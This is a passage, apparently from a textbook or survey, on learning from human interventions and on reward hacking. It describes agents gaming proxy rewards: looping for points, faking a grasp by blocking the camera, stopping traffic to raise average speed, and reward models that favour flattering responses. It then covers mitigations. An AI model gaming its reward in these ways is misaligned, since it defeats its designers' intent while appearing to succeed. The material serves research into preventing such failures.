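The first term in DAgger's bound measures how far the person's steering falls short of optimal. RLIF's bound replaces it with the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the steering and that of the person's judgement about when to take over. The last term covers mistakes too small for the person to take over. Each such mistake reduces the return by up to $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ is how often the agent departs from the person's policy, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that count.

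Suppose the best value is 1, the steering has value 0.70, and the reference policy behind the judgement has value 0.95. With $\delta = 0.015$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 0.15. The shortfall could then be as high as 0.45 for DAgger and 0.20 for RLIF.

These bounds don't establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Both are upper limits on the shortfall, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall. RLIF's $\varepsilon$ is also the larger of two disagreement rates, one for the person's steering and one for the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person would not take over from their own steering. It places the learned policy's value within $\delta\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both $V^{\text{exp}}$ and $V^{\text{ref}}$, so in the example $V^{\text{exp}}$ and $V^{\text{ref}}$ can differ by at most 0.30.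 Someone who steers very badly but judges well when to take over can satisfy the theorem only if $\delta\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is large, which makes the bound weak.

The experiments go well beyond what the theorem covers. Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors of varying skill on three tasks, which were turning a pen in a robotic hand and making a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. The agents received no task reward. Supervisors took over either according to the value-based model above or at random, regardless of how the agent was doing. The pen scores below are success rates in per cent, and on the other tasks 100 matches a strong reference policy. The last column gives the best of four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

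| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak supervisors, RLIF did far better than both imitation and the supervisors themselves. Imitating weak supervisors was worse than doing without them, since an agent that copied only the initial demonstrations scored higher (54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper). But with the strongest walker supervisor, imitation did slightly better than RLIF.

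Performance usually depended mainly on when the supervisor took over. On the walker, Luo and colleagues also varied how well the supervisor judged when to do so. With the best judgement, RLIF scored 109 with the strongest supervisor and 103 with the weakest. With the weakest supervisor and the worst judgement, it scored only 34. So RLIF needs a supervisor with much less control skill than imitation does, but with good judgement about when to take over. The simulated judge could compare the values of two actions at every step and reacted correctly 95% of the time, which would be hard for a person to do.

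Luo and colleagues therefore also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a second task, unfolding a cloth with a hook, it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Success at unfolding is hard to define in code, so the task suits learning without a written reward. These results show that the timing of one operator's corrections was informative enough for two short tasks.

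### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

Pronovost and colleagues object that avoiding interventions determines what the agent does only if the interventions are informative enough. For example, their simulated lander avoided stops by staying away from the ground.

If the lander can only land gently, hover or crash, every policy is a mixture of these behaviours and can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one pure behaviour at each corner. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the rate of stops is highest at the crash corner and falls to zero on the opposite edge, which contains every mixture of landing and hovering. An agent that only avoids stops therefore has no reason to prefer landing to hovering. If the supervisor also stopped the lander for hovering, only the landing corner would be free of stops.

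The general version describes a policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. All possible descriptions form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The policies with the fewest interventions make up one face, which can be as small as a single corner. Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true return between two policies on this face. If the difference is small, any policy that minimises interventions is nearly as good as the best of them. When the face is large, RLIF has no task reward to help it choose among these policies. Its underlying algorithm also favours varied behaviour, so in theory it ends up with the most varied policy that avoids interventions.

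The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the agent near a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one that copies demonstrations. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and $\omega$ is a small weight. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the agent avoids interventions first and uses the prior to choose among the policies that remain. In effect, it receives a reward of $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$ for each action. If the prior descends with probability 0.9 and climbs with probability 0.1, descending earns −0.11 and climbing earns −2.30. A lander with this prior has a reason to come down.

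RIFT provably ends up with fewer interventions than the prior, unless the prior already has the fewest possible, but this does not guarantee success at the task. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that whenever the face contains at least two different behaviours, any selection rule's choice is suboptimal for some task reward. A prior helps only if it contains information about the task that the interventions lack. To check this, they trained a prior on the intervention signal alone. It landed almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it.

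With a more useful prior, RIFT landed in 99% of trials and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the needed stops, RIFT succeeded in 95% of trials and RLIF in 20%. Unnecessary stops hurt RIFT more because they cut attempts short. When a typical successful attempt had a 99% chance of an unnecessary stop, RIFT succeeded in 61% of trials and RLIF in 59%.

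Pronovost and colleagues also tried a supervisor who stopped the lander when it descended as fast as the expert did. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second try, so a prior doesn't have to contain the final solution.

All these supervisors were programs that ended each attempt without showing a recovery. RLIF therefore lacked the human movements it had in the peg task, so the comparison is probably harsher on RLIF than one with takeovers would be.

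An implementation detail can also make an agent avoid stops too strongly. If the learning algorithm treats a stop as the end of the task, the agent loses all later rewards and may avoid stops above all else. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for stops to zero, and the lander still learned to avoid them while its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by having the algorithm count the predicted value of the state after the stop, as if the attempt had continued.

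### Why rewarding human control backfires

An engineer might prefer to reward good behaviour, and define the person's actions as good. Suppose each step under human control earns +1 and every other step 0. A driving attempt lasts 100 steps, and each time the agent swerves, the person takes over for the next nine steps.

| Agent's behaviour | Steps under human control | Return at +1 per human-controlled step | Return at −1 per takeover |
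|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerves once | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Swerves whenever it has control | 90 | 90 | −10 |

The +1 scheme ranks the three agents in exactly the wrong order. The swerve itself earns no reward, but Q-learning passes later rewards back to the action that led to them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the nine human-controlled steps make one swerve worth about 8.6, while driving well is worth 0. Like the corridor's naive bonus, the scheme rewards the agent for recovering but does not penalize it for getting into trouble.

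Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) report this failure from a preliminary experiment in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. Their agent learned nothing useful, however much help it received, because it kept misbehaving so that people would stay in control. They considered adding a reward of −1 for the agent's proposed action during a takeover. But the person's action replaced it, so there was no next state from which to compute its value. Their method avoids the problem by setting the Q-values of the human and agent actions directly.

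The −1 scheme gives the right order here only because the car has to keep driving. If it could park at the roadside without provoking a takeover, parking would also earn 0.

### Pushes as evidence about the reward

RLIF's reward records only that something was wrong, but a push on a robot's arm also has a direction. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug high above a table and a person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push, then returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot is maximising the wrong reward.

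They assume that the reward of a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where the features might include height above the table and speed. The person knows the right weights $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. When the person pushes, the method first spreads the push smoothly along the planned path $\xi_R$ to estimate the path the person wants, $\xi_H$. It then updates the weights,

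$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

and the robot immediately plans a new path. Suppose the only feature is average height, its weight is 0, and the push lowers the path from 40 cm to 30 cm. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1. Each centimetre of height now counts against a path, so the robot keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

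The rule follows from a model in which the probability that a person chooses a correction grows exponentially with the resulting reward minus a penalty for effort. It updates a single best estimate of the weights, and Bajcsy and colleagues don't prove that this estimate converges to what the person wants. Their evidence is a study in which ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with an arm that returned to its original path, and the learning arm's paths were closer to the intended ones. Participants did not find the learning arm more predictable.

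However, the study made the inference easy because the experimenters told participants what the robot should do, and the robot considered only speed and the one feature that needed correcting. In an ordinary room, a push changes many features at once. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) recognise that people also push imprecisely, and they modify the learning to reduce unintended changes. One method, from earlier work, is to update only the feature that changed most.

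Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose a different kind of correction. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving an object solves the problem, that object must have been the cause. They tested this in a scene where a laptop, which the arm should avoid, stood beside a harmless cup. Every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects when trained on corrections to the arm's movement. When trained on edits to the scene, one model learned roughly the right rule, while the others still avoided too wide an area or failed to connect the rule with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would find editing the scene natural.

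Jeon and colleagues use one formula to infer a reward from pushes, stops and demonstrations, treating each as a person's choice from a set of options. For a push, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, each of which would have changed the robot's path differently. For a stop, the options are the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and the path it had planned. If people always choose the best option, the formula reduces to a set of constraints, and the robot can discard any reward function under which another option would have been better.

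This explains why corrections can leave the goal undetermined. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room without walking on a rug. A demonstration shows that the rug is bad and that the goal is good, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended elsewhere. Every corrected path still ends at the goal, so a correction shows only that the rug is bad. Likewise, the lander's supervisor gave it no reason to land.

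### Written rewards as evidence

The same reasoning applies to a reward function that someone writes by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people design rewards with particular environments in mind. A designer might reward a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. If there was no lava where she tested the robot, she had no reason to mention it, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava elsewhere.

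Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose proxy rewards that produce good behaviour *in the training environment*. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there. The probability that the designer really wants the weights $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

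where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a hypothesis gets no credit for making everything look good.

Suppose one hypothesis gives lava a weight of 0, another gives it −10, and the two are equally likely at first. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is 0 for every behaviour there. Both hypotheses therefore fit the written reward equally well and keep a probability of 0.5. In a new environment, a shortcut across one square of lava saves four steps worth 1 each. The shortcut gains 4 if the weight is 0 and loses 6 if it is −10, an average of −1. A robot that averages over both hypotheses therefore goes round, while one that treats the written weight of 0 as correct crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell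 and colleagues also make the robot risk-averse, which gives it more reason to avoid the lava.

In their simulations, this robot avoided lava much better than one that took the reward literally. It also coped with misleading sensors. In training, two sensors always identified the same squares as targets. In the new environment, one sensor classified some squares as targets while the other classified them as grass. The literal robot went to those squares, but the robot that was uncertain about the reward went to a square that both sensors identified as a target. However, a risk-averse robot may also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful.

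According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the inference requires the robot to know not only the reward itself but also which proxy rewards the designer chose from and how the robot would have behaved under each. Having several written rewards also helps. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them as independent evidence.

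Corrections can add to this evidence in situations the designer never considered. Suppose nobody included half-inserted memory cards when training the success classifier, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to half insertion counting as success. It leaves a card half inserted, and a person pushes it all the way in. The person is more likely to push if half insertion is a failure, so under the choice formula the probability that it counts as success falls below 0.5. But if the robot's features do not distinguish a half-inserted card from a fully inserted one, the robot cannot represent either hypothesis, and further pushes won't teach it the difference.

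## Experiments in which agents over-optimised an intermediate reward

A success classifier that accepts half-inserted memory cards ranks a bad outcome level with a good one. A worse proxy reward ranks the bad outcome higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and under the reward the designer really wants. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

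$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

An agent that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises its score and makes the result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values that at 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but not if it can vary its behaviour at random. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

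Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any random mixture of actions, a proxy such as an intermediate reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves this ranking.

The definition is strict because it counts even pairs of policies that no training run would reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents find the bad policies and how much damage follows.

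### Four ways for an intermediate reward to go wrong

In the oldest failures, agents moved in loops to collect the same reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist rode in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal and not penalised for riding away. In 2016, Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, but still scoring higher than human players usually do. A potential-based reward fixes both problems by removing the gain from looping. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists three Atari games in which agents likewise repeated a route that kept yielding a small reward.

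An agent can also satisfy a sub-goal without getting closer to the goal. In 2017, Popov and colleagues tried to train a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red block's underside, which is high when the block sits on another. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raised its underside. Requiring the red block to rest on the blue one would rule this out, but the arm would earn the reward much less often.

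Sometimes it is better to fix the environment than the reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived by triggering a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which usually need rewriting, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which usually need fixing, though the boundary is fuzzy.

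Wrong weights can cause problems even when each term in the reward is sensible on its own. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system in which an AI model writes and revises reward code. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a box, stand behind it, put both hands on it and push it to a target. The reward included terms for hand contact, the box's forward motion and its progress towards the target. Motion and progress outweighed contact, so the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and shoved. The success rate did not reflect this error because the box still reached the target.

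The system fixed the reward by multiplying the motion and progress terms by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0, the multiplier is 0, and pushing earns nothing. The system also increased the weight on contact and reduced that on speed. Over several rounds of revision, a model's rating of how well the behaviour matched the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

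The remaining failures come from errors in a learned reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was trained to grasp an object using a reward model based on human judgements of its behaviour. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped the human judges see depth. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward kept the ball going back and forth instead of winning points. Pan and colleagues also cite Atari agents that trained against a frozen reward model and ended with high predicted scores but low real ones. The usual fix is to keep collecting human judgements during training, so that the reward model is trained on the new behaviour. In language models, learned rewards often give higher scores to long or flattering responses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward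 Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to reducing many human aims to a single score.

### More capable agents

These cases show that agents can over-optimise an intermediate reward, but not when they will. Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic study of when this happens, using four simulated environments and nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one environment, an agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the others, it sets the level of social distancing during a COVID outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays Riverraid.

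"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts flaws in proxy rewards into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy contains the right aims in the wrong proportions. In an *ontological* error, it measures a concept in the wrong way, for instance by using average speed to represent short journeys. In an error of *scope*, it measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic speed near one junction. The researchers then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

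| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell in larger networks | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
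| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest abrupt change came from rewarding average speed where a side road joins a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars smoothly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the cars on the side road permanently, which raised the average speed because traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

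Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training under the misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks did not reduce it.

Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward gives little protection against over-optimisation, because the two were still positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but each detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

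The experimenters introduced the flaws deliberately, so the five failures in nine do not show how often ordinary intermediate rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on how the experimenters defined the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public sees an emergency. In the insulin simulation, the proxy rewarded lower health risk, while the true reward was the patient's expected cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed these roles in its insulin simulation, treating cost as the flawed proxy and health as the true aim.

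### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model trains on a learned proxy. The proxy scores finished responses, so it is an outcome reward rather than an intermediate one, but it raises the same problem because it substitutes for human approval, which is too expensive to measure at every update.

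Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human approval was too expensive for the experiment. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained a language model on the scores from one of these smaller models while recording the gold model's scores.

They measured the distance the language model had moved from its starting point as

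$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average log-ratio between the probability of a response under the trained model and its probability under the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of training and $\beta$ how quickly that benefit decays. At the peak, the slope is zero:

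$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Substituting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, about 2.7 times $d^*$.

If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 7.4$ with a gain of about 1.5, and at $d \approx 20$ the model is no better than before training. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.15, the peak moves to $d \approx 20$ and the gain doubles to about 3. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed roughly constant.

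Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data rather than deriving it from theory, and they note that it probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They had better evidence for a companion formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, without further training. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

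Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but couldn't describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. They model training as choosing among responses with normally distributed quality, using $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$. The largest possible gain then grows roughly as

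$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\; \log M\}}$$

Once the distance $K$ from the initial model reaches about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling $M$ raises this limit by only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

They tested how peak gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%, although the square root had a clearer advantage with larger reward models. These tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing responses. Gao and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement, so the numerical limit doesn't apply directly to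 reinforcement learning.

The two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited a proxy more, while Gao and colleagues found that the true reward of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and their models started from a competent policy, whereas the control agents learned from scratch and could settle on any policy.

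### Stopping early

Stopping training when the true reward peaks would prevent over-optimisation, but a designer who can't measure the true reward can't tell when it peaks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that doesn't require this measurement.

The explanation uses the same geometry as the lander's triangle, with each policy a point inside a solid with flat sides. Suppose a robot has three hours a day. Cleaning a room takes two hours and tidying a room takes one, with at most two rooms to tidy. The owner wants clean rooms, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room cleaned or tidied. The robot starts idle and does more of both until it runs out of time at one room cleaned and one tidied, for a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 1. After that, it can raise the proxy score only by cleaning less and tidying more. It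 ends up tidying two rooms and cleaning half a room, for a proxy score of 2.5 and a true score of 0.5.

So the true reward can rise while the agent moves freely and fall once it has to slide along a boundary. The rule detects such boundaries by the slowdown in the proxy's growth. If $\eta_i$ describes how often policy $\pi_i$ takes each action in each state, training stops when

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

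where $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, treating both as arrows in this space. In the cleaning example, the angle is 45° and the threshold is 1. The proxy grows by 1.41 per unit of movement before the boundary and 0.45 after it, so the robot stops in time. A designer who wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15° would have a threshold of 0.37, and the robot would carry on.

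Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with a wide range of random true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule and the correct angle, this never happened. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. The rule suits tasks where a bad policy is much worse than a mediocre one. It is hard to apply to large environments, where measuring $\eta$ is resource-intensive and noisy.

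### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial model, though they suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing, because it compares the agent's actions with those of a reference policy, state by state. Over a long task, small differences in action can lead to very different states. For example, an agent that gives slightly too little insulin each time acts much like the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

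They therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are these frequencies, the agent maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ measure increases much more than the KL divergence when the agent often does something the reference policy rarely does. If the agent spends 10% of its time on a behaviour that the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time on, this adds 9.9 to $\chi^2$ but only about 0.46 to the KL divergence.

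Like inverse reward design, the penalty relies on designers choosing proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, and this stops being true only when cars start blocking side roads. Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. With $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy reward under the reference policy, they prove that the agent improves on the reference policy in true reward whenever its proxy gain exceeds the penalty.

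Their tests included traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had studied, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The scores below are true rewards, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
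| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy, which confirms that these proxies are dangerous to optimise freely. The insulin result best supports the argument about visited states, since the action penalty prevented disaster but brought no improvement. In the pandemic simulation, even the better penalty achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

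The table makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because it gives each penalty's result at the strength that achieved the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure that reward has to guess the strength, although the penalty on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths. The method also needs a reasonable reference policy, which may not exist for a new task unless someone provides demonstrations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops an alternative that trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst-case true reward consistent with the assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

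### Evidence that intermediate rewards help

Failures of intermediate rewards attract more attention than successes, and training without these rewards also has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 16 simulated robot tasks, using the same learning algorithm. Twelve were tabletop tasks, such as inserting a peg, and each policy trained for 50 million steps. A video-capable language model scored how closely the behaviour followed the instructions, with a maximum score of 1.

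| Reward on the 12 tabletop tasks | Success rate | Match with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hand-written intermediate rewards | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Agents trained with hand-written rewards succeeded more than four times as often as agents rewarded only for success. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, improved on hand-written rewards by having a language model write them. The model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using the agent's success rate and statistics for each term in the reward.

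These numbers give the model no information about how an agent succeeded, so the Reward Design Agent adds it. The system first splits the instructions into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, a model analyses videos of the trained agent, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. These descriptions guide the next version of the reward code. In effect, an AI model replaces the person who writes corrections, and the system applies them to the reward function instead of the agent.

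The difference mattered most on the other four tasks, in which a humanoid robot had to use its whole body. With the hand-written rewards, the robot succeeded in only 8% of trials. In the box task, it reached the box but failed to deliver it. With the Reward Design Agent, the robot succeeded in 42% of trials, and with Eureka slightly more often, but its behaviour matched the instructions less closely with Eureka (0.47, compared with 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent). Eureka's robot threw the box to the target instead of pushing it.

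Lee and colleagues also added the new components to Eureka one at a time, testing them on the box task and a task of plugging in a charger. Watching the videos improved the match between behaviour and instructions by far the most, from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. But rewards for subtasks could still conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

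The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human designers. Their rewards came with the benchmarks and stayed fixed, while the automated systems revised theirs over five rounds based on how this particular algorithm behaved. An engineer with the same opportunity might have fixed many of the failures. The automated search also needs a lot of computation, with 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one. All 16 tasks ran in simulators, where the reward code can read the exact position of every object. A real robot has to estimate those positions from its sensors, and any errors in the estimates carry over into the reward.

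## Driving and game simulators: corrections against dense rewards

Driving simulators also give reward code exact positions, so a designer can reward a car for every metre of progress. Engineers call a reward dense when it arrives at nearly every step. Peng and colleagues compared simulated cars trained on human takeovers alone with cars trained on the simulator's dense reward, which is about as close as any experiment comes to testing the two signals directly against each other.

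### The MetaDrive reward

Most of the comparison took place in a driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) describe in *MetaDrive*. The simulator assembles random roads, and the agent steers, accelerates and brakes to get a car past traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles to its destination. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres moved along the route since the last step |
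| Speed | 0.1 × current speed ÷ maximum speed |
| Crash | A penalty for hitting a vehicle or object |
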